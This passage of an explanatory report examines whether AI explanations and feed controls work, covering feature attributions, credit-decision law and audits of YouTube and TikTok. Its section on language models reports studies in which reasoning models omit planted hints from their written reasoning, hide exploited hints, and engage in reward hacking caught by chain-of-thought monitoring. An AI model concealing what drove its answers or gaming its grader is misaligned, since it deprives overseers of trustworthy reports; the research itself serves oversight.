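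The credits also depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose the bank's data include monthly repayments, which rise and fall exactly with debt, and the analyst adds them to the explanation. Under the realistic method, income's credit goes from 0.35 to 0.37, while debt and repayments get 0.12 each. Debt's credit roughly halves, although every prediction stays the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different figures if one of them counted a stand-in for a sensitive trait as a separate feature.

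### Why the numbers are neither causes nor advice

Income's 0.35 describes how the model reached its prediction, but it is not evidence that low income causes people to default. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) shows that, in general, a feature's Shapley value has no relationship to whether the feature causes the outcome. For example, recent use of a payday lender might have a high Shapley value, even though it could be a result of money trouble that began for other reasons.

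A value of 0.35 for income also doesn't show that earning more would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, SHAP and similar methods cannot be relied on to beat random guessing about whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output.

To see why, suppose a model uses only income, and predicts a risk of 0.5 for this applicant and 0.2 for the average one. The credits have to add up to the difference, so income gets 0.3. Two models could make these same predictions, and so give income the same 0.3, even if earning another $1,000 would lower the applicant's predicted risk in one model and raise it in the other.

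The theorem is about what can go wrong across all the models that a network could represent, and a particular bank's model may have fewer of these problems. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples. Their remedy is to change the income, run the model again, and compare the results. Repeating this many times can answer the question better than an elaborate attribution. Applicants usually can't run this test themselves, although the bank easily can.

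Ranking features by importance doesn't require exact scores, but *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. Suppose a bank has two equally accurate models, and one relies more on debt while the other relies more on repayments, which are correlated with debt. If the bank replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking has to change. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unordered.

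### What happened when researchers tested heatmaps

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that judging a heatmap by whether it highlights something sensible, as people tend to do, can be badly misleading. They replaced the learned values in trained image classifiers with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the model learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change.

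Two methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, kept producing almost the same heatmaps as the researchers scrambled the model's layers. The heatmaps from ordinary GradCAM and plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did change. Results for other methods were less clear. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been scrambled, even though the values showing which pixels counted for or against the answer no longer matched the original ones.

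The likely reason is that some methods mostly trace the edges in a picture. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar images from an edge detector, which uses no trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird", so a viewer could easily mistake it for an explanation.

Conclusions about particular methods became less certain when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the scrambling test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on images built so that only one of several objects determined the correct label. Even a method that passes may be inaccurate, since its heatmap can change when the model changes and still highlight the wrong thing.

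A more practical test is whether an explanation would reveal a flaw that nobody suspected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built flaws into models. For a model that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to rely on the tag. Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

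When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, feature attributions generally highlighted it. The methods performed poorly on the blur even under these conditions. On images without the tag, the heatmaps did not clearly show that the model was flawed. Heatmaps also produced false alarms by highlighting the tag for models that did not use it.

The same team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for use. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating for flawed models was 4 when people saw no explanations. Among people who weren't warned about possible flaws, the median was 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation tested, so they were more doubtful but did not reject the models. The median fell to 2 only among people who were warned and saw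 how much the model relied on specific concepts, such as stripes. Because someone has to name those concepts in advance, this technique is better for confirming a suspected flaw than for finding an unexpected one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues, contrary to the general conclusion, that some may detect unknown flaws.

### Do language models report what influenced them?

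Language models can explain themselves in words. Reasoning models write out step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this working as text, just as it generates the answer, and may leave out something that affected the result.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts their results and repeats the experiment on 12 reasoning models, including one that the Anthropic team had tested. The model answers a question without a hint, then answers it again with one, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

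The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation was not a sign of a complete one. The Anthropic team also tested models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints, and the hints appeared in those models' reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young's figures are much higher. The 12 models, which anyone can download, changed their answers to match a hint in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. The reasoning acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, and false claims that the model had previously chosen the same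 answer 35.5% of the time.

This isn't evidence of a year of progress, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments and scored 74.8% in the second. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first test, and the grading differed. When Young scored the same responses with a second method, which accepted almost any mention of a hint without asking whether the reasoning depended on it, the overall rate rose to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little without the details of the test.

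These figures are for the models' written reasoning, which many users never read. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

A more recent experiment suggests that omissions are less common when a model needs its written working to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could normally answer. A simple hint gave a wrong answer outright. A complex hint gave it as a small puzzle, such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is option C.

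Every model followed at least some of the simple hints. To measure how often models did this without mentioning the hint, Dhoot and colleagues took the share of questions on which a model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted the share on which it chose that answer when given no hint. For simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, GPT-5.5's result fell to 5 points, and most other models were close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always showed the calculation.

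This is encouraging, because elaborate misbehaviour presumably takes some working out. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model is unable to solve the puzzle silently or just less likely to use a hint once it has to reason about it. Models also differ in how much they can do without written working. Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers almost as well without it, while most of the other models needed it. Companies often show outsiders only a summary of a commercial model's reasoning, so some of the omissions may come from the summary.

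### Can an incomplete explanation still help developers?

Leaving out a hint does not necessarily make the rest of an explanation false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that searching for particular words can also wrongly suggest that a hint influenced the model, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect.

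Developers may not need a complete account. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Anyone who knows the missing fact can still follow the working. They argue that developers should ask whether the reasoning contains enough for a monitor to predict the behaviour it is meant to detect. By that standard, leaving out a plan to cheat is harmful in a way that leaving out a simple multiplication is not.

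Feature attributions can be defended in a similar way, as leads for developers to test. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) cite a well-known demonstration in which an attribution method revealed that an image classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. A developer who saw this could test the idea by changing the background, and then retrain the model on wolves without snow. The attribution only has to suggest what to test, because the test shows whether the classifier relies on the snow. The wolf classifier was a research example, so it does not show that an explanation led to a repair in a product.

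The best-documented use in working systems comes from OpenAI. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI say the company already does this with its most advanced reasoning models and the agents it uses internally. It looks for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. This is evidence that incomplete explanations can expose faults in deployed systems, but it is the company's own account and does not show that a particular detection led to a fix.

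The benefit could also disappear if developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed misbehaviour, because the model might learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought, and tolerates some ugly reasoning to keep it informative.

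## Do explanations help the people whom automated decisions affect?

When a bank rejects an application, the applicant has to decide whether to contest the refusal and, if it stands, what to change before applying again. An explanation could help with both. To contest the decision, applicants need to know what data the bank used and what rule it applied. To succeed next time, they need to know what change they could make that would be enough for approval. European and American law give them part of this information, but the most relevant studies don't show whether it helps them overturn wrong decisions or win later approvals.

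### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and they can usually give their side, contest the result and have a person intervene.

The leading case on what counts as a meaningful explanation began when a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good, although the assessment had found the opposite.

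The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and the company must give an explanation even if its system is complicated. The court added that a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result, might be sufficient.

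An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to get much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list she could have checked whether the company was telling the truth. A short, readable explanation is more useful to most people, but they cannot check whether it is true. If a company objects that the details are trade secrets, a court can examine them in private, according to the Data Protection Hub's summary of the case.

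CK's case also involved two companies, one that calculated the score and another that refused the contract. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the scoring company could have argued that it had not refused anyone.

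CK spent years trying to use her right to an explanation, which few people would do over a €10 phone contract. An Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce the decision because it thought the company had already done enough. The CJEU ruled more than five years later.

The GDPR right is also narrow, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to decisions an organisation makes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so a member of staff can be involved. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be on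 the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as employment, education and essential services. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a contributor to AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, as Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk. Lawmakers did not change Article 86, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before then.

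Some people may have to wait much longer, because the amended Act covers a system already in use when the high-risk rules start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the rule would let a bank keep an old credit model unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still cover its fully automated refusals.

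### What American lenders have to disclose

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons or notify them of their right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific. It is not enough to write that someone "failed to achieve a qualifying score", under the rule quoted in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* by America's Credit Unions, a trade association.

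Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, even if an applicant would find them odd, such as the age of a car. The Bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant could probably guess that they had moved too recently, but not whether they should wait six months or five years before applying again.

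Lenders also have some choice over which reasons to give. The commentary allows them to compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. These invented figures show how the choice can matter:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 25 | 40 |
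| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 17 |

The applicant's largest gap is in length of residence when compared with people who narrowly passed (10 points, versus 5 for payment history), but in payment history when compared with all applicants (20 points, versus 12 for length of residence). This doesn't matter if the lender lists both factors, but a model may use dozens, and if the lender gives only four reasons, its choice of comparison can determine which ones the applicant sees. Feature attributions have the same weakness because they also depend on a point of comparison.

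In a circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders using AI not to pick reasons from the agency's sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately describe why the model had refused someone. The agency withdrew that circular and a similar one from 2022 on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the regulation's commentary still requires accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes three major changes to the wider regulation from July 2026 in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The changes weaken protections against discrimination, but none concerns the duty to give reasons.

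American applicants can also challenge bad data. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, they can request a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors, as the CFPB explains in *What is a notice of adverse action?* The reporting company must then investigate and correct any mistakes it finds. But a corrected report does not automatically reverse the lender's decision, so the applicant may have to apply again.

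### A counterfactual for a refused loan

Take the simple bank from earlier, which adds three points for each missed payment and one point for every $5,000 of debt. Suppose it refuses anyone with more than 10 points. An applicant who has missed two payments and owes $30,000 scores 12:

(2 × 3) + (30,000 / 5,000) = 12

Software that produces counterfactuals looks for the easiest change that would have led to approval. If x is the applicant's current data and x′ is a changed version, the task is:

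minimise cost(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≤ 10

With $20,000 of debt, the applicant would have scored 10 and got the loan. With one missed payment instead of two, the score would have been 9. Both counterfactuals are true, and which one the applicant sees depends on how the developer measures the size of a change. If the software treats one missed payment as a smaller change than $10,000 of debt, it will recommend having missed fewer payments, which the applicant cannot do.

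Restricting the software to things people can change makes sense for someone planning a second application, but it can hide what they need to contest the first decision. If the bank had recorded one of the missed payments by mistake, the applicant would want to know that correcting it would be enough for approval. The expert in CK's case gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the personal data that the company would have to disclose. People can't change their age, but they might well want to challenge a decision if a younger person would have got the contract. An explanation that mentions only debt could leave them unaware that their age had counted.

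Changes that are possible may still be impractical. An applicant who can spare $200 a month would need 50 months to pay off $10,000. If they skipped another bill to pay it off faster, they would have a third missed payment and 13 points, which is worse than where they started.

The bank may also update its model in the meantime. Suppose it starts to add one point for every $4,000 of debt. After four years of careful repayments, the applicant owes $20,000 and scores 11:

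(2 × 3) + (20,000 / 4,000) = 11

A bank can refuse an applicant again even though they did exactly what its explanation implied. The explanation may still have been faithful to the model that made the original decision. It would also fit the CJEU's suggestion, which concerns what would have changed the original result and doesn't cover later decisions.

A bank could promise to honour the old target for a fixed period. This would protect applicants who act on its advice, but the bank might then have to lend to people whom a better model considers too risky. Exact targets also make the score easier to game. Without some commitment from the bank, people may reasonably mistake a counterfactual for an offer, when it only describes a past decision.

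### What do people do with the information?

Researchers call an explanation actionable if it helps people act on it. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with different kinds of information. Each participant worked through a scenario with a mock-up of an AI system, which recommended drug doses to the doctors and course placements to the teachers. From the interviews, the researchers compiled a list of 12 kinds of information and 60 actions people might take with that information.

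Most of the actions were mental. Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 changes in belief, understanding or intention, 270 steps in the outside world, such as calling a pharmacist, and 200 interactions with the system, such as asking for more information. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, replied, "I think I would trust the application more." The researchers count such responses as actions because they can shape what people do later. That is reasonable for a doctor choosing a dose, but someone refused a loan still won't have one if they understand the decision better and do nothing.

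Information about how to get help or give feedback prompted the most outward steps. Participants also wanted to know what would happen next and how quickly. One teacher pointed out that a correction that took a semester would come too late to help place a student. Another, told that a system was 95% accurate, wondered whether people in the other 5% would know how to correct the mistake. This suggests that a refusal letter might help more by naming someone who can review the decision and giving a deadline for their reply than by describing the model in more detail.

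This evidence is only suggestive, because the participants were professionals using a system, not people affected by its decisions. They also described what they would do in a hypothetical case. Patients and students might want different information, and they would have less power to act on it.

A field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers provides better evidence that personal credit information can change behaviour. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) tested messages telling borrowers that they could see their FICO score, a widely used American credit score. Borrowers who received the messages made fewer late payments than those who did not, and their scores rose.

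The experiment shows that people can improve their finances after a simple prompt, which is encouraging for anyone designing better refusal letters. But the prompt was about a score rather than an explanation, and the borrowers weren't responding to a refusal. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a list of reasons would have the same effect, or that a counterfactual would work better than the prompt.

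Lenders could test whether explanations help by randomly varying the letters they send to refused applicants. Some applicants would get the usual reasons, some would also get a counterfactual, and others would get the usual reasons with a simple way to request a review. Over the next few years, the lender would record how many people in each group asked for more information, disputed their data, appealed, won their appeals, reapplied and got a loan. A short quiz could check whether they understood the letter. Benefit agencies and online platforms could run similar trials and measure how many payments or accounts they restored, and how long people had gone without them.

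The success rate of appeals could be misleading in these records. Suppose 10,000 people receive the usual letter and another 10,000 receive a fuller one. In the first group, 100 people appeal and 40 win, while in the second, 300 appeal and 90 win. The success rate is lower in the second group, at 30% rather than 40%, but more than twice as many people have a decision reversed.

Approval rates can mislead in the other direction. In *Know Thyself*, Amit Kumar explains why free credit reports might raise the share of mortgage applications that lenders approve. Some people would spot a problem and fix it, but others would see a bad record and either not apply or turn to lenders that specialise in risky borrowers. The approval rate could therefore rise even if no more people got loans. A trial would have to follow everyone who was originally refused, including those who never applied again.

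## Do feed controls change what a recommender system shows?

Pressing "Not Interested" can remove most videos on a topic from a feed, at least for automated accounts that press it every time the topic appears. Such buttons seem to do much less for real people, and a topic can come back if they start watching it again. Unlike an explanation, a feed control is supposed to change the system's output, so researchers can test it by looking at the feed.

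### Why one press may change little

Recommender systems learn from implicit and explicit signals. People give implicit signals just by using the app, such as watching a video to the end, which suggests interest, or swiping past it after a second, which suggests a lack of interest. They give explicit signals on purpose, by liking a video, following its maker or pressing "Not Interested". Implicit signals are far more plentiful because everyone who opens the app has to watch or skip each video.

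X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its main feed in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and it shows how a system can combine the two kinds. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, a model predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on a post, such as sharing it, lingering over it, blocking its author or pressing "not interested". The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for unwelcome actions, and adds up the results:

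score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

Suppose a video app works the same way, with invented weights of 1 for watching to the end, 2 for liking and −5 for pressing "Not Interested". For one user and one cooking video, the model predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.02:

(1 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.1) − (5 × 0.02) = 0.7

The next best video, about football, scores 0.35. The user then presses "Not Interested" on another cooking video, and the predicted chance of another press rises from 0.02 to 0.08. The cooking video's score drops to 0.4, which is still higher than the football video's. If the user also begins to skip cooking videos, and the predicted chance of watching one falls to 0.3, the cooking video's score drops to 0.1 and the football video ranks first.

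The effect of pressing the button therefore depends partly on a weight that the company chooses. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a formula that Twitter published earlier gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, and the system did not appear to use how long people lingered on a post. The institute approved of both choices because people linger over trashy posts they would never share. The 2026 code does predict lingering.

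The effect of a feed control also depends on how much the model learns when someone uses it. *CoNRec* (2026) points out that negative feedback is much sparser than positive feedback, so models trained on long histories of what people enjoyed tend to overlook it. Some companies try to learn more from implicit negative signals, such as skips, instead. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) reports that users of a live app pressed "dislike" less often after its recommender began learning from such signals.

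A button press is also ambiguous, since someone who rejects a video of a chef shouting at a trainee may dislike the chef, the shouting or cooking in general. When Goyal and colleagues had people build their own feeds, seven participants found that the system had wrongly inferred why they reacted to a post.

### Two audits of YouTube

The best-known test of feed controls is *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study of YouTube for the non-profit Mozilla Foundation that used data from 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. What the button did depended on the volunteer's group, according to *Meager and inadequate*, the part of the report that describes the experiment. In four randomly chosen groups, it secretly pressed one of YouTube's own controls, and in a fifth it sent YouTube nothing.

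The researchers then paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. Research assistants judged whether the two videos were too similar in about 40,000 pairs, and a model trained on their answers estimated the rest. In the group whose button presses were not sent to YouTube, about 2.3% of pairs were too similar. YouTube's controls prevented 11% to 43% of these unwanted recommendations, according to Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*.

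Even "Don't recommend channel", whose meaning seems clear, did not always work. It reduced the share of pairs with a recommendation from the rejected channel from about 0.4% to 0.1%. Some people may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla doubted that this explained every remaining recommendation.

In a statement reproduced by 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, and complained that the report didn't account for how its systems work. The first point is a fair objection, because Mozilla counted a similar video from another channel as a failure even if YouTube had never promised to remove it. But it also means that someone trying to avoid a distressing subject shouldn't rely on the controls.

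A second audit, also from 2022, found that one of the buttons could remove most of a topic after all. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran 139 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. It then tried to get rid of the subject by repeating one tactic 40 times. By the end of the first stage, the subject filled between 20% and 37% of homepage recommendations. The two audits almost reversed each other's rankings:

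| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The figure for "Dislike" in the second audit comes from accounts that disliked videos they had already watched. The topic's share rose by 32% on accounts that only refreshed the page, so time alone does not explain the falls. But the percentages are rough, because each combination of topic and tactic involved five accounts with ten recommendations each.

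Differences in design could explain much of the gap. The automated accounts repeatedly pressed the same button on the same subject, and those testing "Not interested" watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button on whatever annoyed them, and may have kept watching similar videos or also used YouTube's own buttons. Liu and colleagues therefore measured efficacy under nearly ideal conditions, while Mozilla came closer to measuring effectiveness in ordinary use.

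The audits also used different measures: Mozilla counted later videos that resembled the rejected one, while Liu and colleagues counted those on the same broad subject. Accounts that used "Don't recommend channel" saw almost nothing more from the channels they had blocked, but YouTube kept recommending other channels on the same subject. "Not interested" removed many of those recommendations too. The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because blocking a channel was also the most effective control in Mozilla's audit when the researchers looked only at videos from different channels.

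Both audits found that the controls worked less well on the recommendations beside a playing video than on the homepage. Mozilla found them somewhat less effective there, and Liu and colleagues found that no tactic had a significant effect. Their accounts always opened a video on the unwanted subject before recording what appeared next to it, so YouTube may have been matching that video. People who keep opening videos about a subject should expect to see more of them alongside, even if they have used the controls.

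### What happened when TikTok accounts changed their minds

In a newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect lasts. They studied TikTok's main feed, which relies heavily on implicit signals. They chose cooking as a fairly harmless topic, fitness because it can promote unhealthy body ideals, and sports betting because it is linked to addiction.

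In the first phase, an automated account searched for a topic (cooking, betting or fitness) and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. ChatGPT classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions, hashtags and similar text. Cooking and betting each came to make up 44.5% of the feed, and fitness 38%. For accounts that skipped every video, the figures were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for betting and fitness.

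The researchers then cloned the accounts so that several could start the next phase with identical histories. They recorded the data the TikTok app had sent about what an account watched in its feed, changed the data to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them to TikTok again. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos. In a check with cooking videos, the feeds of four clones contained about as much cooking as the original's.

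In the second phase, some clones skipped videos on the topic, while others watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". A preliminary test with cooking videos also included clones that kept watching. In that test, cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The 4.75% share was not significantly different from the share in a feed with no personalisation.

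These accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so they sent TikTok both a positive and a negative signal about the same video. The "Not Interested" button evidently outweighed the viewing, but it was not always better than skipping. Kaplan and colleagues ran the experiment five times for each topic, and the button removed significantly more than skipping did in three runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting. In the other five runs, skipping did about as well.

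In the third phase, half the clones went back to watching the topic, and the other half continued to skip or reject it. The researchers counted a relapse if an account that had gone back saw significantly more of the topic than its counterpart that had not:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
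| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The button gave more lasting protection than skipping, but renewed viewing overrode it in a third of the runs. Whether that is a fault depends on the user. Someone who lost interest in cooking videos and then starts to enjoy them again would probably want the feed to show more of them. But someone trying to stop gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment, which is when they most need the control to keep working.

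Betting videos are rarer, so accounts may have had fewer chances to watch one and revive the interest. The lower counts for betting therefore don't necessarily mean that TikTok protects people better from it. Every account that stopped pressing the button also started watching again, so the audit didn't test what happens to people who stop pressing it but don't go back to watching.

Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would get the same results. Their accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything and followed nobody. Each account had a single interest and rejected it more persistently than most people would. Real users might also watch other topics while rejecting one, which could help to push it out of their feeds. The audit covers one period, and TikTok can change its system at any time. The researchers add that a statistically significant drop can still fall short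 of what users expect, so their results don't contradict people who say the button didn't work for them.

### The legal duty to offer a choice

Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, said in Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* that a button that doesn't do what it promises violates the EU's Digital Services Act. Whether TikTok's button violates the Act would depend on what TikTok promises, and in his own experiment the button usually worked. The Act's specific rules on recommender systems concern whether people can choose how a platform selects their content, rather than whether a button like this works.

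Article 27 of the Act requires online platforms to state the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. A platform that offers several versions of its feed must let people choose one and switch at any time. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version that does not use profiling, which means using personal data to infer what someone is like or wants. A version without profiling might show what is popular or new.

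Such a feed could help someone who keeps being shown material they regret watching because of their past behaviour. It is less suited to avoiding a particular topic, because a system with no information about a person has no basis for leaving that topic out. On TikTok, 8.5% of videos were about cooking even for the account that had shown no interest in it.

The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how auditors checked compliance with the recommender rules in the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY looked at recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options influenced them, but did not report by how much. At Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach.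 Its reports on the two platforms were nearly identical.

KPMG, which audited TikTok, was more candid and said it could not get enough evidence to determine whether changing the options had altered recommendations appropriately throughout the period. TikTok therefore got a negative conclusion, while the other platforms got positive ones on evidence that Solarova and colleagues consider no stronger. The main difference may have been how much proof each auditor wanted, so the verdicts alone don't show that TikTok's controls were worse.

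Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe more thorough tests. The researchers recommend adding automated accounts to the official audits. To test the feed without profiling, auditors could give two accounts opposite histories, switch both to that feed, and check whether they then saw feeds as similar as those of two new accounts.

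### Feeds that people describe in words

Large language models let people say what they want from a feed instead of hinting at it with buttons. But people often leave out things that matter to them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one participant asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours without naming a sport, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. When a chatbot asked which sports, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

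The experiment's 400 participants first each wrote a plain description of a feed they would like. A chatbot then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they liked or disliked in posts. The other half got written advice to think about the same things and wrote a second description. A language model built a feed from each description by choosing among up to 20,000 stored posts from the social network Bluesky, and participants compared their two feeds side by side.

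Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on their interview, 29% preferred the one based on their plain description, and 23% had no preference. They approved of 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the other feed. Written advice made no significant difference, which suggests that the interview questions helped more than the reminder to be thorough. Some people who preferred the plain version found the interview feed too repetitive. Popowski and colleagues had participants rate only the top 20 posts in each feed, so participants might have tired of a feed they initially liked within a week.

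Goyal and colleagues used live Bluesky posts in two studies, which had only seven and ten participants. The second study compared three sets of controls. The simplest had buttons on each post, the next added filters and requests in plain language, and the fullest also let people adjust weights and see which preferences had affected a post. A language model suggested rules for the user to accept, and the ranking system applied them as written, so requests were not weighed against guesses based on viewing habits. Several participants found a simpler set more demanding than a richer one. They trusted the controls more when they could see that a request had worked and could undo mistakes. However, because rules were easy to add, they could pile up and need clearing out later.

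Most people can't replace the ranking in the feeds they use. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that tries to influence the YouTube Shorts feed from outside. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid. If the feed drifts from those wishes, the extension searches for suitable videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube registers the interest. It can also insert wanted videos and hide unwanted ones itself.

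Fifteen people tried the system over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used the full system, and the other seven used a manual version in which they could write the same kinds of preference but had to remember to update them and restart the background process themselves. Content that people had asked for made up 49.3% of the feed with the full system and 20.3% with the manual version. Some of that difference came from 107 videos that the extension inserted directly, so the difference overstates how much YouTube's own recommendations changed.

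The two versions of the extension did not differ significantly in how much content people saw that they had asked to avoid. This doesn't show that filtering fails, because both versions hid such videos automatically and Barua and colleagues had no group without a filter. The experiment therefore can't estimate how much the extension helped people avoid content, which is the part of feed control most relevant to harm.

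## Do people use safety controls, and does harm fall when they do?

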